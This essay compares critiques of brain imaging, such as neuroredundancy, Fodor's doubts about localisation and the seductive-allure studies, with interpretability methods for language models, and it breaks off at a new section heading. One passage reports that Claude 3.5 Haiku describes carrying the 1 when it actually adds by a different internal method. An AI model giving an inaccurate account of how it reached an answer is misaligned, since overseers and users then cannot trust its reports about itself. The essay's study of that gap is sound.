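# Does looking inside a system explain more than watching what it does? Neuroredundancy in brain imaging and AI interpretability

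## What it means to look inside a brain or a language model

Psychologists learn about people mostly by watching what they do and asking them questions. Neuroscientists also measure the brain, and they have long disagreed with critics about how much those measurements add. In 2013 the psychiatrist Sally Satel and the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld used the word "neuroredundancy" for brain-scan findings that repeat what people already knew without the scan. There is now a similar disagreement about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers can record and alter a model's internal workings while it runs.

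A person asked what 36 + 59 is and how they got the answer may well reply that 6 and 9 make 15, so they wrote the 5 and carried the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) put the same two questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model answered 95 and also described carrying the 1. When the researchers traced the calculation inside the model, they found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92, while a parallel pathway worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results together gave 95.

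Behavioural evidence is what a system does or says in response to inputs, including its errors, its response times and its reports about itself, such as the story about carrying the 1. Inside evidence comes from measuring or intervening on the internal parts and states of a brain or a model. AI researchers make the same distinction between black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which also read or alter its internals.

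Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it learned to explain addition by imitating human text, but separately developed its own way of adding during training. Behavioural tests might also have exposed this mismatch. A schoolbook adder that forgets to carry answers 85. An adder whose rough estimate slips might answer 85 or 105, and might also slip on sums that need no carrying, so researchers could tell the two apart by collecting enough errors. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend this sort of behavioural work, in which researchers look for patterns of failure that point to a particular algorithm.

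### What brain scans and brain stimulation measure

Most of the findings in dispute come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels respond by sending more blood, which usually supplies more oxygen than the neurons consume. The extra oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties, and the scanner detects that change.

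This signal is slow and coarse. According to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the blood response peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event. Most adults can finish an easy sum in less time. The scanner also averages the signal over voxels, blocks of tissue that are typically several millimetres wide and contain many thousands of neurons.

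The brain is always active, so the raw signal during a sum means little by itself, and researchers usually report the difference between two tasks or conditions. Fresnoza, Christova and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, scanned 16 volunteers while they solved 36 single-digit multiplications and 36 subtractions such as 15 − 8. A questionnaire asked whether they had remembered or calculated each answer. Calculated problems produced a stronger signal than remembered ones in areas that included the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the upper rear part of the brain, and a weaker signal in areas that included the left angular gyrus, which lies lower down. *Processing Pathways in Mental Arithmetic* reports a compatible result for addition, with more signal in the angular gyri for easier sums such as 14 + 3, though at a lenient statistical threshold.

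The Graz team needed the questionnaire to compare remembered and calculated answers. The volunteers reported the difference themselves, and the scan showed where it appeared in the brain.

*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) tested how well differences in blood oxygen track differences in neural activity by separately measuring oxygen use in 40 people during mental calculation and other tasks. Where the fMRI signal rose during calculation, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1% on average, as the standard account predicts. Where the signal fell, oxygen use hardly changed on average. But in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. *Task-evoked deactivations* similarly found that glucose use rose in some regions where the signal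 was flat or falling.

In 2014 the neuroscientist Martha Farah agreed that the complaint about blood oxygen was partly true, but thought critics went too far in using it against brain imaging as a whole. *Brain Scans*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, sets out her case. The newer measurements strengthen the complaint but don't refute brain imaging as a whole. A rise in signal averaged over a wide region is still a reasonable sign of more activity, but a fall in signal, or the result from a single voxel, is much less reliable.

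Even a perfect activity map would not show whether the active area matters to the answer. To find out, researchers need cases in which something has disturbed the area, such as a stroke or tumour. Fresnoza and colleagues cite patients with damage near the left angular gyrus who could no longer add or multiply but could still subtract, but also a patient with damage there who could still multiply. Surgeons can disturb an area during an operation by passing a current directly into the exposed brain. In healthy people, researchers can briefly disrupt a small area with magnetic pulses through the skull.

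The Graz team did this with the same 16 volunteers, choosing the targets from their scans. Fifteen minutes of pulses to the left angular gyrus slowed multiplication, and also slowed subtraction when people were remembering the answer. The same treatment of the left intraparietal sulcus did not slow calculation, although the scans had linked that area to it. The sulcus may still be involved in arithmetic. Earlier experiments with faster pulses there had disrupted two-digit addition, and the slower pulses may have been too weak, or other areas may have compensated. The result shows that activity on a scan is a poor guide to what an intervention will do.

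### What researchers can read in a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of simple units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. Ordinary software can save every activation, but working out what they mean is difficult.

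A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a crude version, in which researchers record the activations while the model processes various texts about cats and treat their average as the "cat" direction. A researcher could likewise train a probe to read, before the model answers, whether a sum will end in 5. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but the model might not use it.

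An attribution score estimates how much one input word or internal unit contributed to an output. Many scores use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the unit's value changed slightly.

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a very large set. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

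Several researchers now dispute this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view, calls the new one a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant function, though some do mix several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

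*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still be used for different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in the paper, for example, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends partly on how broad a "meaning" may be, and the researchers have not agreed on that.

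Circuit tracing links units or features into a graph that shows which ones influenced which others as the model produced an answer. Lindsey and colleagues used it to explain how a model adds 36 and 59, with 30 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They traced a stand-in that only approximates the original model, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

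Researchers test such a hypothesis by changing an activation in the real model and watching the output. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text unrelated to school arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the graph. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts interpretability methods into those that observe and those that intervene, the same distinction that separates a brain scan from a magnetic pulse.

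### Description, prediction, explanation and control

People who say that evidence from inside a system "helps us understand" it may have different aims, and the same evidence can be useful for one aim but not another.

Description means stating what is in the system and when it is active. The scanner result for remembered answers is a description, and so is the list of inputs that activate the 6-and-9 feature.

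Prediction means saying in advance what the system will do. Anyone who has watched Claude 3.5 Haiku add correctly can predict that it will answer 95, so a trace of that sum improves the forecast very little. The trace would be more useful if it could identify sums the model is about to get wrong. Predicting what one part of a model will do also may not help much in predicting the model's answer. For example, Tigges and colleagues report that a short description of a neuron lets another model distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

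An explanation gives the reason the answer came out as it did. Williams and colleagues write that interpretability researchers want explanations of how organised causal interactions among parts produce a phenomenon. The two pathways are an explanation in this sense. They account for both the 95 and the 1995 in the *Polymer* citation, two results that no one would connect from the story about carrying the 1.

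Control means changing what the system does. Williams and colleagues regard it as a main benefit of knowing a mechanism, since the mechanism shows where to intervene. The switch from 1995 to 1998 is an example of such control. Yet people can control a system with almost no explanation of how it works. The *Neuron Persona Library* took a language model with 442,368 neurons, pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. This shows which neurons can change the answer, but does not explain why the model gives its usual answer.

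Parts of a model that are useful for controlling its behaviour can be less useful for detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How access to a model differs from access to a brain

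Nobody could run the *Neuron Persona Library* experiment on a person. Magnetic pulses affect a patch of brain tissue and can't target a single neuron, while a programmer can set one activation in a language model to an exact value and leave the rest alone.

A researcher can also restart a model from the same state, which was not possible with the Graz volunteers. They attended three stimulation sessions at least a week apart, and the share of answers they remembered rose from 43% in the first session to 53% in the last because they had been learning the problems. To allow for such changes, the researchers had to randomise the order of the sessions and stimulate a control site. With a model, a researcher can make two identical copies, change one number in one of them, give both the same sum, and attribute any difference in the output to that number, provided that the software's random choices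 are also fixed.

Behaviour is also easy to collect. The Graz team gathered 17,280 answers from 16 people in 48 sessions of about two hours each. Lindsey and colleagues ran their model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to chart when particular features were active, and a computer can repeat the run at will.

White-box methods show the inside of a language model far more exactly than fMRI shows the inside of a brain. But researchers can also collect much more behavioural evidence from a model, including answers to any follow-up question, so it is harder to show that looking inside explains more than behaviour does. Access to the inside also varies between models. Anyone with enough computing power can open a model such as Qwen, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers set by training). For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders usually have only the inputs and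 outputs, unless the company gives them access.

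## The charge that brain scans tell us what we already knew

Satel and Lilienfeld discuss neuroredundancy, or "things we already knew without brain scanning", in *Brainwashed*, their 2013 book about the overselling of brain science. Adam Gopnik quotes that phrase in *Mindless*, his review of *Brainwashed* and several other books. He also quotes their example of a researcher who insisted imaging shows that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a "real disorder".

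Clinicians diagnose PTSD from what patients say and do, such as describing intrusive memories of a terrible event and avoiding anything that might bring those memories back. Once a clinician knows this, a scan showing unusual brain activity adds nothing about whether the patient is ill. Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* gives the similar example of a teenage defendant, whose immaturity most people can recognise without a scan. Gopnik's example is a teenage boy who leafs through the *Sports Illustrated* swimsuit issue while areas of his brain associated with sexual desire "light up".

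The argument behind these examples starts from materialism, the view that mental life depends entirely on physical things. In *Neuro-backlash?*, a blog post defending their position, Satel and Lilienfeld (2013) accept that every experience corresponds to physical events in the brain. Anyone who agrees, and who has learned by watching or asking a boy that he feels desire, knows before any scan that some activity in his brain corresponds to that desire.

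A blank scan would not have changed anyone's mind either. Gopnik points out that if nobody could find the emotion in the boy's brain, he would still be feeling it. Observers would reasonably blame the scanner, because its signal is coarse. But a result supports a claim only if a different result would have counted against it, so these observers can't treat brain activity as confirmation that the boy feels the emotion. In Gopnik's view, the scan adds only a "false gloss of scientific certainty".

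The researcher who called PTSD a real disorder may have had a better point in mind. Some people suspect that patients exaggerate or invent their symptoms, and a scan that could separate genuine cases from faked ones would be useful. But it would have to improve on the interviews and questionnaires that clinicians already use. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new measure improves prediction beyond existing measures. Lilienfeld treats it as a basic requirement for any new psychological measure, and a finding that patients differ from other people on average does not meet that requirement.

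The argument works against claims that a mental state exists or has some basis in the brain, but it can fail against more specific claims. For example, no one could have worked out from the Graz volunteers' questionnaires that the left angular gyrus would give a stronger signal for remembered answers. Whether such new findings are worth knowing is a separate question, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised 14 years before *Brainwashed*.

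### Fodor's question about location

In a 1999 essay for the London Review of Books, Fodor asked why newspapers were so interested in where things happen in the brain. He accepted the findings for the sake of argument, including a report that one place in the brain responds to "lettuce" but not to "roast beef". But he couldn't think of a question about the mind that these findings answered.

Fodor did think it was worth asking whether the brain does different mental tasks in different places. In his account, empiricists think all mental processes consist of patterns of association, so they would like any part of the brain to be able to do much the same work as any other. Rationalists think there may be many kinds of thinking, so they expect specialised areas. Other beliefs depend on the same dispute. People who say learning Latin trains the mind for designing bridges assume that the two tasks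 use the same abilities, as do people who believe in general intelligence. The dispute is also relevant to how much of the mind is innate, since someone who thinks much of it is innate would expect specialised areas in infants as well as adults.

Fodor was puzzled that anyone should go on to ask which area does what. Someone who wants to understand a car engine needs to know that the carburettor mixes air with petrol, but not where the carburettor is, unless they are thinking of taking it out. Similarly, a surgeon has to know which parts of the brain handle language to avoid cutting them, but Fodor could find no theoretical question about language that depended on where those parts are.

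Fodor wondered whether brain findings had the appeal that Bernard Shaw mocked in a fable. Shaw's heroine meets the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who explains that he drills holes in dogs' mouths to show that expecting food makes them salivate. She replies that people already knew this, and Pavlov answers that now they know it scientifically. Fodor thought that people had likewise always known that nouns differ from verbs, and would go on believing it even if nobody ever found the two in different places in the brain. He argued that anyone who treats brain studies as the best source of knowledge about the mind must think that facts about the brain are more fundamental than facts about the mind. He thought this made sense only if brain and mind were different kinds of thing, which is the dualism that brain scientists reject.

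Fodor also worried that brain imaging, which is expensive, would take funds and graduate students away from other psychological research. He described a dinner at an imaging centre where he kept asking the researchers how they chose which tasks to scan, and got the impression that they didn't much care.

Fodor's objection differs from neuroredundancy because he calls the finding useless, even though it is new. Nobody knew where the brain responds to the names of vegetables until someone looked. His objection is easier to answer. Fodor thought it worth asking whether the brain has specialised areas, but not where they are. Researchers can hardly show that such areas exist without finding some of them, and it helps their case if they find the same area in one person after another.

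His exception for taking out the carburettor also covers more than he acknowledged. Disabling a part is one of the main ways to learn what it does, and the Graz team relied on scans to choose where to aim their magnetic pulses in each volunteer.

Fodor considered one way that location might inform psychology directly. If similar mental processes were usually close together in the brain, a brain map could lead psychologists to change how they classify those processes. But he saw no good reason to think that similarity of function predicts closeness in the brain.

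### Levels of explanation

Another of Satel and Lilienfeld's arguments applies even to brain findings that are new and useful. They regard the brain and the mind as different levels of explanation of the same phenomenon, and they think that people often lose valuable information when they move down from the mind to the brain. Their first example is a chemist who could analyse the ink in a Shakespeare play without learning what the play means. In their second, taken from the psychologist Jerome Kagan, a viewer walks slowly towards Monet's painting of the Seine at dawn until the scene breaks up into small patches of colour.

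They accept taking a complex thing apart to study it, but they object to what they call eliminative reductionism, the claim that the material level will eventually explain everything mental and leave no need for psychology. They concede that the philosophers who expect this may be right, but they think it won't happen in the foreseeable future.

The ink and paint examples count against measuring the wrong physical facts, but they don't show that the right ones would fall short. Chemical analysis misses the play because it doesn't record how the ink is arranged. A record of exactly where the ink lay on every page would contain the whole text, and a complete record of Monet's patches of colour would be enough to reproduce the painting.

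A better argument for levels of explanation is that a record of the ink in a play leaves out the English a reader must know to understand it. A commenter on Satel and Lilienfeld's post made a similar point about brains, which produce normal speech and social responses only in a body that lives among other people. A complete description of one brain would leave out both the body and the other people.

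Satel and Lilienfeld call their view "property dualism", and several readers objected to the label. Philosophers normally use it for the claim that mental properties exist in addition to physical ones. The argument from levels supports only a weaker view, called predicate dualism. It holds that we need more than the vocabulary of physics to describe and explain the weather, for example, even though the weather contains nothing beyond what physics describes. The argument is therefore about which explanations are useful, and a strict materialist can accept it.

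Satel and Lilienfeld apply this charge to addiction, which most researchers in the field describe as a brain disease. They agree that long-term drug use often changes the brain and that medications such as methadone can help. But they say that understanding the neural mechanisms typically matters less for treatment than understanding the psychological and social causes. They also say that certain psychotherapies for depression seem to work at least as well as medication and do more to prevent later episodes.

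These claims are about the treatments of 2013, and better drugs could overturn them. They are also weaker evidence about causes than about remedies, because the best treatment for a condition need not act on its cause. Another reader of the post noted that existing treatments for addiction and depression, including psychological ones, are not very good, so the excitement about brain research seemed to that reader a reasonable response to promising new methods.

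Schwartz, Lilienfeld and colleagues take a milder position in *Psychology and Neuroscience*, writing that neuroscience should supplement the other branches of psychology, not replace them. Researchers who want to know how immigrants adjust to a new country, for instance, may do better to study perceptions and behaviour than brains. The paper replies to critics, including Warren Tryon, who had proposed neural-network models as a framework for all of psychology. Schwartz and colleagues answer that showing how a theory could account for something does not show that it does. They add that nobody has yet worked out the rules, called bridge laws, that would connect brain functioning to psychological processes.

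Critics can't make both the levels argument and the charge of neuroredundancy against the same finding on the same point. According to the levels argument, moving down to the brain loses something from the psychological account, so the brain finding can't simply repeat what psychologists already knew. Each complaint may still be fair to some findings.

### Redundant findings and mistaken ones

The snack company Frito-Lay commissioned a brain-scanning study to help it sell more crisps to women. Women who looked at a shiny bag had increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with guilt, so the company switched to matte bags. But activity in that region is also associated with pain, decision making and motivation. The company had relied on reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is occurring because a brain region associated with it is active.

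Scientific American lists reverse inference and neuroredundancy as separate pitfalls. Reverse inference can produce a false conclusion. The women may have felt no guilt, in which case Frito-Lay changed its packaging because of a mistake. A neuroredundant finding is true but already known, like the researcher's claim that PTSD is a real disorder. Strictly, a finding can't be both mistaken and redundant, because nobody can already have known something false. Science-Based Medicine also distinguishes neuroredundancy from statistical errors, such as those behind a famous scan that appeared to show a dead salmon thinking. Better statistics can remove the salmon result, but they can't make the swimsuit finding more informative, because nothing was wrong with it.

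A science can also produce redundant findings without being redundant itself. Researchers with a new instrument have good reason to test it first on something they already understand. When a thermometer reads 0°C in melting ice, they learn nothing new about ice, but they have a reason to trust the thermometer elsewhere. Some brain scans that confirm the obvious are useful in this way, as long as researchers don't present them as discoveries about the mind.

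Satel and Lilienfeld did not attack neuroscience as a whole. They wrote that a complete description of human experience needs both the brain and the mind, and that they were glad to see no backlash against the field. According to Scientific American, their book also credits imaging with clarifying the structure of the brain. Fodor was harsher, but he was criticizing the use of imaging to locate mental functions, and he acknowledged that brain scientists do many other things.

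### Whether brain talk makes explanations more appealing

The remaining part of the charge is that brain findings lend false certainty to what people already thought. This is a claim about how audiences react, so psychologists can test it. The answer affects how much harm redundant findings do, but not whether they are redundant.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Participants read explanations of psychological phenomena and rated how satisfying they were, from −3 to 3. One of the 18 phenomena was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one was that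 people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Other versions of both explanations attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry seen in brain scans.

The added neuroscience contributed nothing to the logic of the explanation, mainly because, according to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, it restated information from the description in neuroscience terms. The experiment is therefore close to a laboratory version of neuroredundancy.

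Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The superfluous neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was included. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the test on bad explanations in five experiments. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that the neuroscience text raised ratings by 0.40 points on the seven-point scale.

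Brain images are a separate matter, although people often conflate the two. Weisberg's participants saw no images. The usual evidence for the effect of images comes from a different 2008 study, by David McCabe and Alan Castel. In one experiment, people read a news article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a picture of a brain, then rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The picture raised agreement by 0.26 points.

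Michael and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated the effect of the picture at 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The idea they failed to confirm has been called the "amazingly persistent meme of the overly influential image", a phrase they credit to Martha Farah, the neuroscientist who defended brain imaging against the complaint about blood oxygen.

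Farah had also objected in 2013 that some of McCabe and Castel's comparisons were unfair. In another of their experiments, people read that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and that television might therefore improve mathematical ability. Some saw a bar chart of the total activity in the lobe, while others saw a brain picture that also showed where in the lobe the activity fell. The argument depended on the two activities looking alike in the brain, so the picture gave readers more evidence than the chart did. Readers who found the picture more convincing may have been responding to that evidence rather than to the appeal of an image.

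*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) studied text and pictures together in four experiments with 385 college students. According to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, the students preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience text, and adding a brain image made no further difference.

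Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found that neuroscience information had a small average effect on the judgments of people without specialist training, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Text had more effect than images. With outlying results removed, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they understood it, but only 0.09 when they said whether they were convinced. The true effects may be smaller, since the pattern of results suggests that some small studies with null findings went unpublished.

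The effect may also have little to do with brains. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people like any explanation that refers to a more basic science. They ranked six fields from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Some participants read explanations that stayed within one field, while others read versions with irrelevant information from the next, more basic field. In an item about why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby, the version with added chemistry mentioned testosterone.

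The 259 participants rated explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. The versions with added information averaged 1.26, and the plain versions 1.04. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Within individual fields, the added information clearly raised ratings only in psychology. The effects in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were in the same direction but fell short of statistical significance. In social science, information from psychology lowered the ratings. Participants also scored neuroscience higher than physics on a combined measure of rigour, difficulty and prestige, so the standing of neuroscience may still account for part of its appeal.

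Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to replicate the journal version of the study. That attempt may not have been sensitive enough to settle the matter, because it also failed to show clearly that people prefer good explanations to bad ones, a particularly strong effect in the original. The results in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain away. Its three preregistered experiments used similar and sometimes identical materials, and did not find that reductive information made explanations more satisfying. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, or may be changing over time.

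The original effect of neuroscience text has held up better, though not for everyone. In a preregistered online study, Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, who ranged from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Superfluous neuroscience raised the ratings of people with less expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise rose. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they included the superfluous neuroscience.

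The same team also reports a classroom exercise in which 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with neuroscience added. The bad one scored close to zero either way. The exercise used only one item, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with few items could easily give a misleading result.

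*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, offers a reason why irrelevant technical language sometimes makes explanations more satisfying. Its nine experiments, with 6,698 people, used explanations from several sciences. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular answer said only that crushing the sweet can produce visible light. People found circular answers like this more satisfying when they included jargon, such as a mention of colliding "charged leptons". Adding jargon did not make people more satisfied with complete explanations, which described each step from cause to effect.

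Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. People rated the circular explanations with jargon lower when the researchers asked them to write their own explanations. This account fits Weisberg's bad explanations well but the PTSD case less well, because someone who says that PTSD is a real disorder is making a claim, which may have no explanatory gap for the brain scan to fill.

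A study of people's existing opinions comes closer to that case. In two experiments reported in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) asked participants to read a newspaper article about a hypothetical neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the outcome agreed with what they already believed, but rated the identical study poorly when it went against their beliefs. If people respond to scans of PTSD patients in the same way, those who already think the disorder is real will accept the evidence, and those who suspect the patients of pretending will find fault with it.

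## The reply that neuroscience dissolves older explanations

Gopnik agrees that many brain findings repeat the obvious, but he also relays a reply from Patricia Churchland's 2013 book *Touching a Nerve*. Churchland is a philosopher who has argued since the 1980s that philosophers need to learn neuroscience. In Gopnik's summary, the strength of neuroscience lies "not so much in what it explains as in the older explanations it dissolves", though Churchland's own claims go further.

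### What Churchland claims

In a harsh review of *Touching a Nerve* in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Colin McGinn quotes Churchland on why she took up neuroscience in the mid-1970s. She had reasoned that if mental processes are brain processes, nobody can understand the mind without understanding how the brain works.

Churchland answered McGinn in a letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with his response. She wrote that knowledge of the brain is necessary for understanding the mind, but not sufficient. Wood needs oxygen to burn, for example, but oxygen alone won't set it alight. In her view, understanding the mind also requires psychology, genetics, linguistics, anthropology and the study of animal behaviour.

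She also denies that explaining the mind through the brain makes the mind unreal. Janssen (2015), in *Patricia S. Churchland. Touching a Nerve*, quotes her comparison with fire, which is that people who learn fire is rapid oxidation don't conclude that fire doesn't exist. Religion Dispatches' *It's All In Your Head* accepts this but objects to her calling oxidation the "real underlying nature" of fire, since fire is also a technology, a weapon and a religious symbol.

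Churchland does expect some everyday ideas about the mind to change or disappear. People explain each other's behaviour with beliefs, desires and moods, and she regards this everyday psychology as a loose sort of theory. In the interview *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy* (Churchland and Mölder, 2015), she compares it to everyday physics. Nobody consciously invented either, but both let people make predictions, and both can be wrong.

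Churchland's standard comparison is with caloric fluid, which scientists once proposed to explain how heat spreads. The idea was useful, but the fluid didn't exist. In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, Churchland (1995) suggests that some psychological categories may turn out to be mistaken in the same way, while others will survive with changes. For instance, researchers have already divided sleep into several stages because brain recordings showed important differences between them.

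Philosophers call this view eliminative materialism. In a discussion with Mölder, Churchland says she now avoids the label and wishes she had never used the word "eliminate", because it led many readers to think she denied that consciousness exists. She says her main target was the narrower idea, which many philosophers held, that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to a sentence. But a rat can know its way home without knowing any sentences. Some cells in its brain each respond to one particular place, both when the rat is there and when it rehearses its routes at rest, so its knowledge looks more like a map.

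*The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine* similarly argues that Churchland and her husband Paul, also a philosopher, oppose particular theories in psychology and linguistics while relying on psychological concepts in their own work. She is therefore closer to Satel and Lilienfeld than the word "eliminative" suggests. She wants scientists to study behaviour and the brain together, so that findings about each can correct ideas about the other. According to the Kirkus review of *Touching a Nerve*, she also attacks exaggerated claims about the brain, which she calls "neurojunk".

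### How a brain finding can dissolve an explanation

Suppose two explanations both fit what a person says and does, but imply different things about what is happening inside them. If researchers look inside and find what only one explanation implies, the other loses its support. It might still be true, but the behaviour that made people believe it now has a better explanation.

Gopnik's main example, taken from Churchland, is a dream in which a monster is chasing you and your legs won't move. A follower of Freud might say that you feel guilty and half want to be caught. Another possibility is that your brain is sending commands to run but something is stopping them from reaching your muscles.

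Most vivid dreams happen during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. *Sleep Paralysis and Lucid Dreaming* describes how the brain keeps sending movement signals that match the dream during this stage, while most of the muscles stay slack. The brainstem blocks movement by sending inhibitory signals to the spinal cord. In some people the block fails, and they kick, talk or act out violent dreams in their sleep. So Churchland says that when the block works, the dreamer really is trying to run but can't.

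The muscle block explains less than Gopnik suggests. It is also there when people dream of running fast or flying, so it can't be the only reason the legs fail in this dream, and it doesn't explain the monster. The sleep researcher Allan Hobson proposed that the brainstem sends nearly random impulses to the cortex, which interprets them using the sleeper's memories. The New York Review of Books contrasts this theory with Freud's, but even if Hobson is right, guilt might affect which memories the cortex uses. Gopnik writes that no "Freudian wave of guilt" is driving the monster, but the muscle block shows only that the legs could fail without any guilt.

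The argument works better for sleep paralysis, in which a person can't move while falling asleep or waking up. About 75% of episodes also involve hallucinations, such as a menacing figure in the room, a weight on the chest or a feeling of floating. *Nightmare Disorder and Isolated Sleep Paralysis* reports that in most surveys 15–40% of younger people have had at least one episode, though in a few the figure is near 5%.

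*Awake or Sleeping?* lists some traditional explanations. In Japan people have blamed a vengeful spirit, in Thailand a ghost, and in Egypt malevolent beings called jinn. Some Americans have concluded that aliens abducted them.

If sleep paralysis happens because the muscle paralysis of REM sleep continues after waking, a recording made during an episode should show the brain waves of someone awake and the slack muscles of someone dreaming. If the cause were an alien abduction, there would be no reason to expect this combination. *Clinical neurophysiology of REM parasomnias* describes an experiment in which Takeuchi and colleagues looked for it by waking 16 healthy volunteers during the night and keeping them up for an hour. Sleep paralysis followed about 9% of these interruptions. During the episodes, the volunteers had slack muscles and alpha waves, a brain rhythm typical of relaxed wakefulness.

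Other recordings fit less well. *Clinical neurophysiology of REM parasomnias* also describes a small study in which brain waves during paralysis resembled those of REM sleep, and a patient with narcolepsy whose chin muscles were active during an incomplete episode. *Characteristics of Sleep Paralysis and Its Association with Anxiety Symptoms, Perceived Stress* says that no theory of how sleep paralysis arises has been fully confirmed. These disagreements are about how sleep and waking overlap, and they don't support the explanation that aliens are responsible.

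The recordings come from sleep laboratories, not from the nights when people believed that aliens took them. The case against abduction therefore depends on how closely those people's reports resemble ordinary sleep paralysis, and much of the other evidence against it is behavioural. People in different cultures report similar experiences but blame different spirits or visitors. Losing sleep makes episodes more likely, which we would not expect if visitors caused them. Scientific American's *Abducted* reports that the psychologist Richard McNally tested people who said they had been abducted and found them more prone than others to false memories in the laboratory.

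A careful psychologist could have rejected the alien explanation on these grounds without recording anyone's brain activity. But those grounds don't explain why the person couldn't move, and most of that explanation came from the recordings. Churchland advises people who often have such nightmares to get more sleep, though they might also have found that this helps by trying it.

### Autism and "refrigerator mothers"

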